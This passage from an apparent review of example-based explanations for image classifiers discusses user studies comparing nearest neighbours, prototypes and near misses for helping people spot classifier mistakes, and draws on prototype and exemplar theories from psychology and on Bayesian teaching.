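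A program can use the same neighbours to correct the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network, the *comparator*, to judge whether two images belong to the same class. They trained it mainly on hard cases. For each training image, they took the nearest image from each of the wrong classes to which the classifier gave the highest probabilities. To classify a new image, the program takes the ten most likely classes and multiplies each one's probability by the comparator's score for the nearest neighbour from that class. In the slides, the classifier gives the tern a probability of 0.64 for Caspian and 0.31 for Elegant, and the comparator's scores are 0.33 and 0.99. The products are 0.21 and 0.31, so the answer changes to Elegant Tern, which is correct.

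For birds, the comparator raised the classifier's accuracy from 85.83 to 88.59 per cent. Participants judged predictions from this improved version, so the mistakes they saw were ones the comparator had not corrected.

Another result helps explain why close neighbours mislead people. When the program re-ranked the classes only by their neighbours' similarity in the classifier's feature space, accuracy was 60.20 per cent, compared with 87.72 per cent when it used only the comparator's scores. So when several species look alike, the nearest image often belongs to the wrong species, and closeness in the feature space is poor evidence that a prediction is right.

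### When most predictions are right

In the bird experiments half of the predictions were wrong, but the classifier with the comparator is wrong on only about 11 of every 100 ordinary bird photographs. At that rate, showing rival classes instead of only the predicted class would help people catch about three more of the classifier's mistakes per 100 predictions, but they would also reject about ten more correct predictions, so they would make more wrong judgments overall. The table gives the same calculation for the displays with matching parts, using each classifier's own accuracy on birds.

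| Display | Correct judgements per 100 ordinary predictions | If people accepted every prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Five neighbours from the predicted class | 83 | 89 |
| One neighbour from each of five classes | 76 | 89 |
| No neighbours | 83 | 86 |
| Plain neighbours that voted | 87 | 85 |
| Neighbours with matching parts (CHM-Corr) | 81 | 83 |

The displays that helped people catch the most mistakes now rank last in their respective experiments. The plain voting neighbours are the only display with which people would do better than by accepting every prediction, because people who saw them rejected very few correct predictions.

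Which display is best therefore depends on how often the classifier is wrong and how much harm each kind of misjudgement does. Showing rival classes would lead people to more correct judgements than showing only the predicted class if the classifier were wrong more than about 29 per cent of the time. At the actual error rate, showing rival classes is worthwhile only if missing a mistake is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct prediction. That could easily be true when the classifier misses a case of pneumonia, but probably not when it misnames a bird.

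The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if mistakes were rarer, but they may not. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments with 349 people who judged a classifier of handwritten digits. People trusted the classifier less and thought it less correct when more than about 4 per cent of its predictions were wrong. People who rarely see a mistake might therefore accept predictions more readily than these participants did.

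A practical compromise is to let the classifier decide the cases it is confident about and ask people only about the rest, where mistakes are more common. The matching-parts study also estimated that, on ImageNet, this would improve on the classifier alone by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the display. On birds, it estimated that plain neighbours would lower accuracy by 0.74 points and CHM-Corr would raise it by 0.77. This fits the calculation, since a display that makes people reject more is most useful where the classifier is often wrong.

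### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Studies of handwritten digits provide more direct evidence that neighbours make mistakes look plausible. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) compared people who saw only a network's predictions with people who also saw nearest neighbours selected by COLE-HP, the method that compares contributions. The neighbours changed only how people judged wrong predictions. People who saw neighbours still recognised these predictions as wrong, but rated them as more correct than the other group did. *Play MNIST For Me!* reports the same shift in both of its experiments.

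Everyone in these studies could read the digits. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) also tested people on digits they could not read. Their 96 participants, all native English speakers, judged 21 predictions for ordinary digits and 21 for Kannada digits. In each set, 12 predictions were correct and nine were wrong. Every prediction came with three neighbours selected by the same method as before.

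| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct predictions | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong predictions | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Correct predictions recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong predictions recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |

On average, people leaned slightly towards agreeing with wrong predictions of Kannada digits. They spent about 15.4 seconds on each wrong prediction in either script, so they did not miss the Kannada mistakes by rushing. The percentages may be too favourable, because they seem to leave out undecided answers. Ford and Keane count 1,144 answers for correct predictions of ordinary digits, but 96 people judging 12 predictions each should have given 1,152.

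Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not improve people's ability to spot mistakes in the unfamiliar script. Their experiment can't show this, because everyone saw neighbours, and people who saw none might have done worse or better.

Before each set of digits, the participants had also seen the average image of every class. Supporters of typical examples want people to use them in a similar way, by studying them once and remembering them for later decisions. The participants still missed more than half of the classifier's mistakes on Kannada digits. They may have forgotten the unfamiliar shapes, or the average images may not have shown them how much each digit can vary. A typical example might be more useful next to the input, where people don't have to remember it.

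### Testing Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection

Ford and Keane (2025) put typical examples next to the input. Their method, FGNS, finds members of the predicted class that match a median image of the class in the parts that matter most. They recruited 98 native English speakers online and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group saw three examples chosen by FGNS with every prediction, and the other saw three neighbours chosen by COLE-HP.

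Each person judged 36 predictions of Kannada digits, half of them wrong. The researchers used the six of the ten digits that the network confused most often. They also recorded how long people took, how helpful people found the examples, how much they trusted the system, and how satisfied they were with it.

| | FGNS | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong predictions | 2.49 | 2.83 |
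| Average rating of correct predictions | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Share of judgements that were correct | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Average time per prediction | 12.93 seconds | 15.68 seconds |

(The shares of correct and wrong judgements don't add up to 1, presumably because people could give the middle rating.)

People who saw FGNS's examples were less convinced by wrong predictions and about equally convinced by correct ones. The difference between the groups was significantly larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones (p = 0.003). People who saw the examples were also faster (p = 0.028). The groups did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.153), satisfaction (p = 0.993) or how helpful they found the examples. Ford and Keane think it may be good that trust did not rise, because people caught more mistakes without becoming overconfident in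 a system they did not understand.

The improvement was modest. Over 36 predictions, a person with FGNS made about two more correct judgements and one or two fewer wrong ones. The average rating of 2.49 for wrong predictions shows that many people were still unsure about them.

The comparison group's ratings are a reason for caution about the size of the effect. Wrong Kannada predictions shown with COLE-HP neighbours got an average rating of 3.15 in the 2022 experiment and 2.83 in this one. The two experiments used different people, different items and partly different digits. These changes alone may have shifted the average by 0.32, almost as much as the 0.34 difference between FGNS and nearest neighbours. Random assignment makes the comparison within this experiment fair, but the advantage could be noticeably larger or smaller in a repeat with other digits.

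The number of participants is also inconsistent. When a test compares two groups, the second number in brackets after F is normally the number of people minus two. Ford and Keane report F(1, 98), which implies 100 people rather than 98. Their test of trust, with eight questions and F(8, 91), also implies 100. Two extra people would hardly change the results, but the paper does not explain the difference.

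A more serious limitation is that no group saw plain prototypes, and no group saw the predictions without examples. If FGNS showed everyone the same three images for each class, as one description of the method implies, a few fixed prototypes might have worked equally well. The repetition could also explain why people were faster, because with 36 predictions spread over about six classes, each set of images would have appeared about six times and people would soon have recognised it. Without a group that saw no examples, we can't tell from the experiment whether FGNS helped people or COLE-HP's neighbours misled them. The results for ordinary digits make the second explanation quite possible.

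### Correct decisions about unusual inputs

The FGNS experiment is the only one of these that directly tests whether more typical examples expose mistakes better than nearest neighbours do. Its ratings of 4.33 and 4.35 also suggest that typical examples don't make people reject correct decisions, at least for clean, centred digits.

But these ratings are averages over all the correct predictions, and typical examples should make people doubt a correct prediction mainly when the input is unusual. If only two or three of the 18 correctly classified digits had an odd shape, people could have doubted those without changing the average much. Ford and Keane do not report separate results for unusual digits.

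The ImageNet experiment that compared neighbours with heatmaps comes closer to testing this. It included photographs that the network had classified correctly but with less than 30 per cent confidence, often because something hid part of the object or the object was an odd example of its kind. One showed a group of African hunting dogs partly hidden by other things. The network labelled it correctly, but only people who were shown nearest neighbours accepted the label. Everyone had already seen three images that the network had confidently placed in the same class, but these were not enough for the people with heatmaps. Neighbours also worked best across the whole set of hard ImageNet images, but this set included wrong predictions made with high confidence, so the advantage may not have come from the unusual inputs.

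A hybrid example might avoid both problems, because it could be similar enough to an unusual input to support a correct decision and still typical enough to expose a wrong one. None of these experiments compares hybrid examples with both plain prototypes and nearest neighbours. Such a comparison would need to include unusual inputs that the classifier gets right and wrong predictions that look plausible, and report the results for each separately.

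Researchers could do part of this work without participants. Ford and Keane report the examples' distances from the input only as averages over correctly and wrongly classified digits together. Separate averages would show whether FGNS's examples are further from the input when the prediction is wrong. If they are not, people would have to catch mistakes using differences that this distance does not measure.

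## Do the examples help people understand the class and the classifier?

A trainee doctor who spends a month with a pneumonia classifier might come to feel that she understands it, learn to predict its answers, or learn what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. People call all three "understanding", but she can have one without the others. For example, if the classifier relies on the metal marker that one hospital places on its X-rays, she could learn to predict its answers perfectly by looking for the marker, without learning anything about diseased lungs.

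Each outcome needs its own test. Questionnaires measure how well people feel they understand. Researchers test whether people have learned the class by comparing their answers on new cases with the true labels, and whether they can predict the classifier by comparing their answers with the classifier's. For the second test, the cases that the classifier gets wrong are the most revealing. If the classifier is right nine times out of ten, a person who ignores the examples and gives the correct answer will match it just as often.

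### Interviews about mock-up explanations

Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 people in and around Vancouver, aged 19 to 73, none of whom had technical knowledge of AI. Each person imagined using AI for tasks such as pricing a house, checking their risk of diabetes or preparing for an exam on birds. The researchers laid out cards, each showing one kind of explanation. For each purpose, such as deciding whether to trust the AI or learning from it, the person picked the most useful cards and ranked them.

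Most participants mistook the typical examples for similar ones, and only a few understood that a typical example represents its whole class. People could easily make the same mistake with a real system, because a typical patient and a similar patient both appear as one patient's record. A healthy young woman who sees a typical diabetic patient and thinks he is the patient most like her may conclude that the program cannot distinguish between them.

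Most participants didn't understand what the typical examples were, so they missed a good use for them. The participant who wanted a typical case "quite similar to me" was an exception. This person would have suspected that the program worked badly for other groups if the typical diabetic patient had turned out to be a man with very different measurements.

Participants understood similar examples at once but were confused when the neighbours had different predictions, and one complained of "too many choices". Jin and colleagues suggest typical examples as a remedy, because typical members of two classes are easier to tell apart than two neighbours. One person preparing for the bird exam also thought clearly separated categories would be easier to remember. But mixed neighbours are a sign that a decision is close, and in the bird experiments people caught more mistakes when they saw neighbours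 from rival classes. When a display is confusing because the case itself is unclear, a tidier display would hide that uncertainty.

The interviews also show that feeling you understand a classifier is weak evidence that you do. The researchers filled in the cards by hand as placeholders, so the cards did not describe any real classifier's behaviour. Participants who looked at similar examples still assumed that the AI compares cases much as people do. Dodge objects to banks that describe their networks this way, but these participants came up with the description without prompting. One of them, aged 33, doubted the risk of diabetes until reading about a similar person who had the disease, and then began to trust the prediction "on an emotional level".

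### Avocados, pears and potatoes

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) measured the feeling of understanding on a much larger scale, with 1,150 users of QuickDraw. In this online game, a neural network tries to guess what people draw. Some users saw *normative* explanations, which are other people's drawings of the same thing. A user who had drawn an avocado would see more avocados. Others saw *comparative* explanations, which are drawings from other classes, such as a pear or a potato. All of these drawings came from the network's training data.

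According to Delaney and colleagues, the explanations had an effect only when the network failed to recognise a drawing. Then, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not reliably improve people's opinion of it.

This result provides little evidence about whether typical or similar examples work better, because the experiment compared examples of the intended class with examples of other classes. Jin and colleagues describe the normative drawings as similar examples and the comparative ones as counterfactual examples. But if the network mistakes an avocado for a potato, the normative examples are avocados. They illustrate the class the user had in mind, not the class the network chose, so they are not neighbours offered in support of its answer. Microsoft's *Image recognition*, a page of design advice that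 uses this display as a model, describes them as drawings that taught the system what an avocado looks like. They therefore sound more like typical examples, although a random avocado from the training data would also fit that description. The comparative drawings are closer to near misses.

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook suggest that the comparative examples did worse because they surprised people and sometimes exposed the network's limitations. Delaney and colleagues add that users could see examples from three different classes at once, which may have been too much to take in. If the first explanation is right, the lower ratings are no argument against comparative examples, because someone who learns that the network confuses avocados with potatoes has learned something true about it. The normative examples improved people's opinion of the network just after it had failed. That may be fair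 if the drawing was bad, but the ratings don't measure whether people got better at predicting which drawings the network would recognise.

### Adding a near miss

*Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming Based on a Near Miss* (2021) hypothesizes that people will find near misses the most helpful kind of explanation for understanding the boundaries of a concept. It gives the example of mushroom pickers, who use pictures to compare an edible mushroom with the toadstool that looks most like it.

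Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, expected something similar and found the opposite. Their program used records of people leaving a pub to predict whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. They recruited 110 people, of whom 89 completed all 12 trials. In each trial, a participant saw a prediction with one of four displays:

- the nearest neighbour alone;
- the nearest neighbour with a table of its similarities to the input and differences from it;
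- the nearest neighbour with the same information as text;
- the most similar case over the limit together with the most similar case under it, so that one supports the prediction and the other is a near miss.

Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future.

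The display with the near miss scored lowest on all three questions. It averaged about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than the neighbour with a table. Compared with the neighbour alone, it scored about 0.3 points lower for being convincing and slightly less than 0.3 points lower for trust. The other three displays did not differ significantly from one another. None of the displays was unpopular, so the near miss only somewhat weakened a good impression.

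About half of the predictions were wrong, and nobody told the participants which. Lower ratings could be good news, because a display should make people less convinced by wrong predictions. Gates and colleagues found that ratings depended on whether the prediction was correct, but they do not report whether the near miss lowered ratings mainly for the wrong ones. It may have, given an earlier study they describe by Doyle and colleagues. In that study, near misses were useful when people thought a recommendation was wrong and made little difference otherwise.

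The answers to the first question are evidence against this. Participants who found the near miss helpful for doubting a prediction should also have said that it gave good information for assessing the decision, but the near miss did worse on that question too. Participants probably had the background to use it, since 90 per cent had studied or worked in science, technology or mathematics. They may have found two cases with opposite outcomes harder to use than one, as Jin and colleagues' participants did.

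### Prototypes and exemplars in psychology

Supporters of typical examples often appeal to psychology for the claim that people think in prototypes, but supporters of similar examples can appeal to psychology too. Zubek and Kuncheva trace the dispute to the 1960s and 1970s, when experiments by Michael Posner and Steven Keele, and later by Eleanor Rosch, showed that people regard some members of a category as better examples of it than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin for birds. According to prototype theory, people put a new thing in the category whose centre it most resembles.

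Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the main alternative, exemplar theory, in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky developed it further. Here people compare a new thing with every example they remember. Nosofsky's model measures the similarity between a new thing and a remembered example by

s = exp(−c × d),

where d is the distance between them and c controls how quickly similarity fades. The distance can give more weight to features that people pay more attention to. The probability that a person chooses category A is then

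(sum of similarities to the remembered As) / (sum of similarities to all remembered examples).

We can apply this to the input at (4.4, 3) among the ten points, with c = 1 and equal attention to both features. Its similarities to the six As add up to 1.05, of which A5 contributes 0.67, and its similarities to the four Bs add up to 0.98. A person who remembers all ten points would choose A with a probability of 0.52. The input has a similarity of 0.07 to the medoid A4 and 0.20 to the medoid B2, so a person who remembers only the medoids would choose A with a probability of 0.27. The two theories' predictions match for an input in the middle of a class and differ for unusual inputs, which are also the inputs on which supporters of typical and similar examples disagree.

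Medin and Schaffer designed an experiment to separate the theories in this way. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) describes it. People learned to sort nine geometric figures into two categories. The figures varied in form, size, colour and position, each with two possible values, written here as 1 and 0. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, so its prototype was 1111. Category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The test concerned the first two figures in A, 1110 and 1010. The last row of the table uses Nosofsky's formula and assumes that each difference between two figures divides their similarity by five.

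| | 1110 | 1010 |
|---|---|---|
| Features shared with the prototype of A | 3 | 2 |
| Other As that differ in only one feature | 1 | 2 |
| Bs that differ in only one feature | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of choosing A, from all nine examples | 0.76 | 0.92 |

People were more accurate on 1010, which has close neighbours in its own category and none in the other, than on 1110. If they had compared each figure with the prototype, they should have found 1110 easier.

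Exemplar theory also explains how people can learn exceptions and take account of variation within a category. Zubek and Kuncheva mention a ball halfway in size between a basketball and a watermelon. People are more likely to call it a watermelon, because watermelons vary in size and basketballs hardly do. Someone who remembered only an average basketball and an average watermelon would have no reason to prefer either.

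Critics reply that we can learn little about ordinary categories from these experiments, because nine figures with four two-valued features are very different from the thousands of birds or chairs a person meets. Yet researchers used this set of categories in more than 30 experiments. People also found it very hard to learn. In one study, only 36 of 96 participants got through all nine figures without a mistake, even after 32 rounds. With so few examples and so little pattern, they may have had to learn the figures one by one. Rosch thought it implausible that people store every example they meet and consult them all.

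Zubek and Kuncheva argue that the two theories differ mathematically only in how many points they store for each category. Some researchers now think people do both, using simple summaries for simple categories and remembering more detail for complicated ones. In a brain-imaging study, typical objects produced activity that was similar within a category and different between categories, but in one region the least typical objects showed this pattern most clearly. This result would fit a memory that keeps both typical and odd examples.

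Neither theory establishes which examples a program should show. Both describe how people use examples they already remember, usually after many rounds of practice, whereas an explanation may contain only three examples. Even a person who stores individual examples might learn most from central ones if they see only three.

### Teaching a class with typical examples

An experiment that Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth published in 1977 is more directly relevant to teaching. MacLellan and colleagues describe how 108 people learned to sort records of fictional people into Club 1, Club 2 or neither. Age, education and marital status determined the right answer, while the name and the hobby were distractions. Half of the participants first studied cards that described the clubs and their prototypes. Everyone then classified 132 records and found out after each one whether they were right.

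People who had studied the prototypes classified the records better. Overall, people were most accurate on the prototypes, even those that had not appeared in training, and their accuracy fell as records differed from the prototype in more features. This is good evidence that people can learn a class from a typical example and use it later, as supporters of typical examples hope. But the other half of the participants got no preparation, so three ordinary members of each club might have helped just as much. Also, nobody saw similar examples beside the record they were judging.

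The categories were also built around prototypes, so knowing the prototypes was bound to help. *Tree Space Prototypes* gives an idea of how well a few typical examples can work on real data. A program that had one prototype for each of two classes, and gave every new patient the class of the nearer one, diagnosed diabetes correctly in 72 per cent of cases. Another method used 461 prototypes and reached only 76 per cent. For pieces of glass from six classes, however, one prototype per class gave 35 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a set of 119. Someone who memorises one typical example per class can therefore learn some classes about as well as from hundreds of examples, but others very badly. People would probably do worse than these programs, which measured distance in ways a person cannot easily copy.

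Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, studied how people choose examples for teaching. They asked 24 adults to imagine training newcomers to recognise species of alien. The members of each species varied gradually in appearance between two different-looking creatures. Participants saw the range and chose one, two or three members to teach with.

When people could choose only one example, they most often chose the midpoint of the scale, which is the most typical member of the class, but they did so in only 26.4 per cent of trials. The two end points came next, at 12.5 per cent each. The average distance of people's choices from the midpoint was not reliably different from that of random choices.

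When people chose two or three examples, they spread them out. Two chosen examples were on average 22.5 percentage points of the scale further apart than random pairs, and the widest gap among three was 33.8 points larger than in random sets of three. The most common pair was the two ends of the scale, and the most common set of three was the two ends and the middle.

Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with those of several programs. One program picked the two or three most typical members of the species. It matched people badly because it picked near-duplicates from the middle, so a system that shows the three most typical members of a class is not choosing as a human teacher would. The programs that matched people best chose a set in which every member of the species resembled at least one chosen example, much as k-medoids does, and some also rewarded differences between the chosen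 examples. In effect, people chose prototypes that cover the class and added the kind of extreme case that MMD-critic would show as a criticism.

The study didn't cover similar examples, because the teachers had no particular case to explain. They also dealt with only one species at a time. A teacher who had to help newcomers tell two similar species apart might well choose members near the border between them. Nobody was then taught with the chosen examples, so we know which examples adults think are good for teaching, but not whether those examples help people learn.

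Examples that are typical according to a real classifier may look quite unlike ordinary members of the class. They would help someone who audits the classifier but harm a student who wants to learn medicine. Medoids chosen from raw data labelled by doctors would suit the student better.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

People start with a strong and often wrong idea of how a classifier works. Glasgow and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants tried to predict how well an image classifier would perform. They did not improve over several trials, and they tended to assume that the classifier sees images the way they do. To correct this, the researchers began showing people other images that the classifier treats as similar to the one in question. This is sensible to try, because a person who sees that the classifier groups zebras with fences has a reason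 to drop that assumption. But the person still has to work out what the images have in common, as the boy on the motorway bridge had to do with sports cars.

No experiment described here directly compares how well typical and similar examples help people predict a classifier's output. *Tree Space Prototypes* comes closest to testing typical examples. In its user study, people predicted the output of a collection of decision trees better with prototypes than with Shapley values, a widely used measure of feature importance that divides a prediction among the features. This supports Karolczak and Stefanowski's complaint that the field relies too much on feature importance. It doesn't show that the prototypes helped because they were typical, since neighbours chosen with the same distance might have helped as much or more.

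Similarity to the input and typicality of a class may not even be the right qualities to look for. *Bayesian teaching* chooses examples by how much they would teach. As Qiu and colleagues explain, Patrick Shafto and colleagues modelled a good teacher as someone who picks the examples that most increase the learner's belief in the correct answer. If the correct answer is a rule θ, and D is a set of examples, the teacher looks for the D that makes this as large as possible:

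P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(D | θ′) × P(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the rules θ′ that the learner considers possible.

Suppose a learner wants to predict the ten-point classifier's decisions and thinks six rules are equally likely. Five assign class A when the first feature is below a threshold, which is 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 or 6.5 depending on the rule. The sixth assigns class A when the second feature is below 2.5. The learner sees two points with their predicted classes and discards every rule that gets either point wrong. The learner's belief in the correct rule is then one divided by the number of rules that remain.

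| Examples shown | Rules that remain | Belief in the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| The medoids, A4 and B2 | 5 | 0.20 |
| The hybrid A6 and the medoid B2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| The two As nearest to (4.4, 3), A5 and A6 | 3 | 0.33 |
| The nearest neighbour and the near miss, A5 and B1 | 1 | 1 |

The medoids are the worst choice here. They are far apart, so most thresholds fit between them, and they differ in both features, so the learner cannot tell which feature matters. A5 and B1 show the learner both where the threshold is and which feature matters.

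A5 and B1 do so well because they lie on either side of the decision boundary, not because they are similar to the input. For an input at (2, 1.9), the nearest neighbour is A4 and the near miss is B1, and this pair leaves four rules. Similar examples are therefore good for teaching the classifier's rule mainly when the input is borderline. The near miss is also essential, although people in *Cases are King* rated this kind of example lowest. Gates and colleagues mention an experiment by Greta Warren and colleagues, also on drink-driving, in which counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions of an AI system slightly more than causal explanations did. The experiment also raised the concern that people overestimate how well they understand causes.

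The calculation assumes that the learner considers the correct rule as a possibility from the start. With photographs, people may never think of the rule that the network uses, and they differ in what they already know. *I-CEE* (2023) describes a method that chooses example images to suit the user's expertise. Its user study compared this method with Bayesian teaching. Participants learned about an image classifier from the examples and then tried to predict its decisions on images of birds and road signs, with four classes to tell apart.

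On road signs, people who saw I-CEE's examples predicted the classifier significantly better. *I-CEE* attributes this to its examples covering all four classes, while those from Bayesian teaching showed the important features of only two, which left people with little information about the others. The paper also reports that people who saw I-CEE's examples were better at predicting the classifier's mistakes, which is the harder and more revealing test.

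On birds, the two groups predicted the classifier's decisions about equally well. People who saw I-CEE's examples tended to agree with one another on which part of the bird the classifier used to recognise each species. With Bayesian teaching, only about 10 per cent named the body for the least auklet, a small seabird, and the rest gave varied answers. Agreeing on a feature did not make people better at predicting the classifier, perhaps because the feature was wrong or because the other group found different clues that worked as well.

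Most people in both groups said the explanations were useful. But 14 people who saw examples from Bayesian teaching found the explanations more helpful for birds than for road signs, compared with seven who saw I-CEE's examples. This fits the gap in the road-sign examples, and suggests that some people can tell when examples leave out part of what they need.
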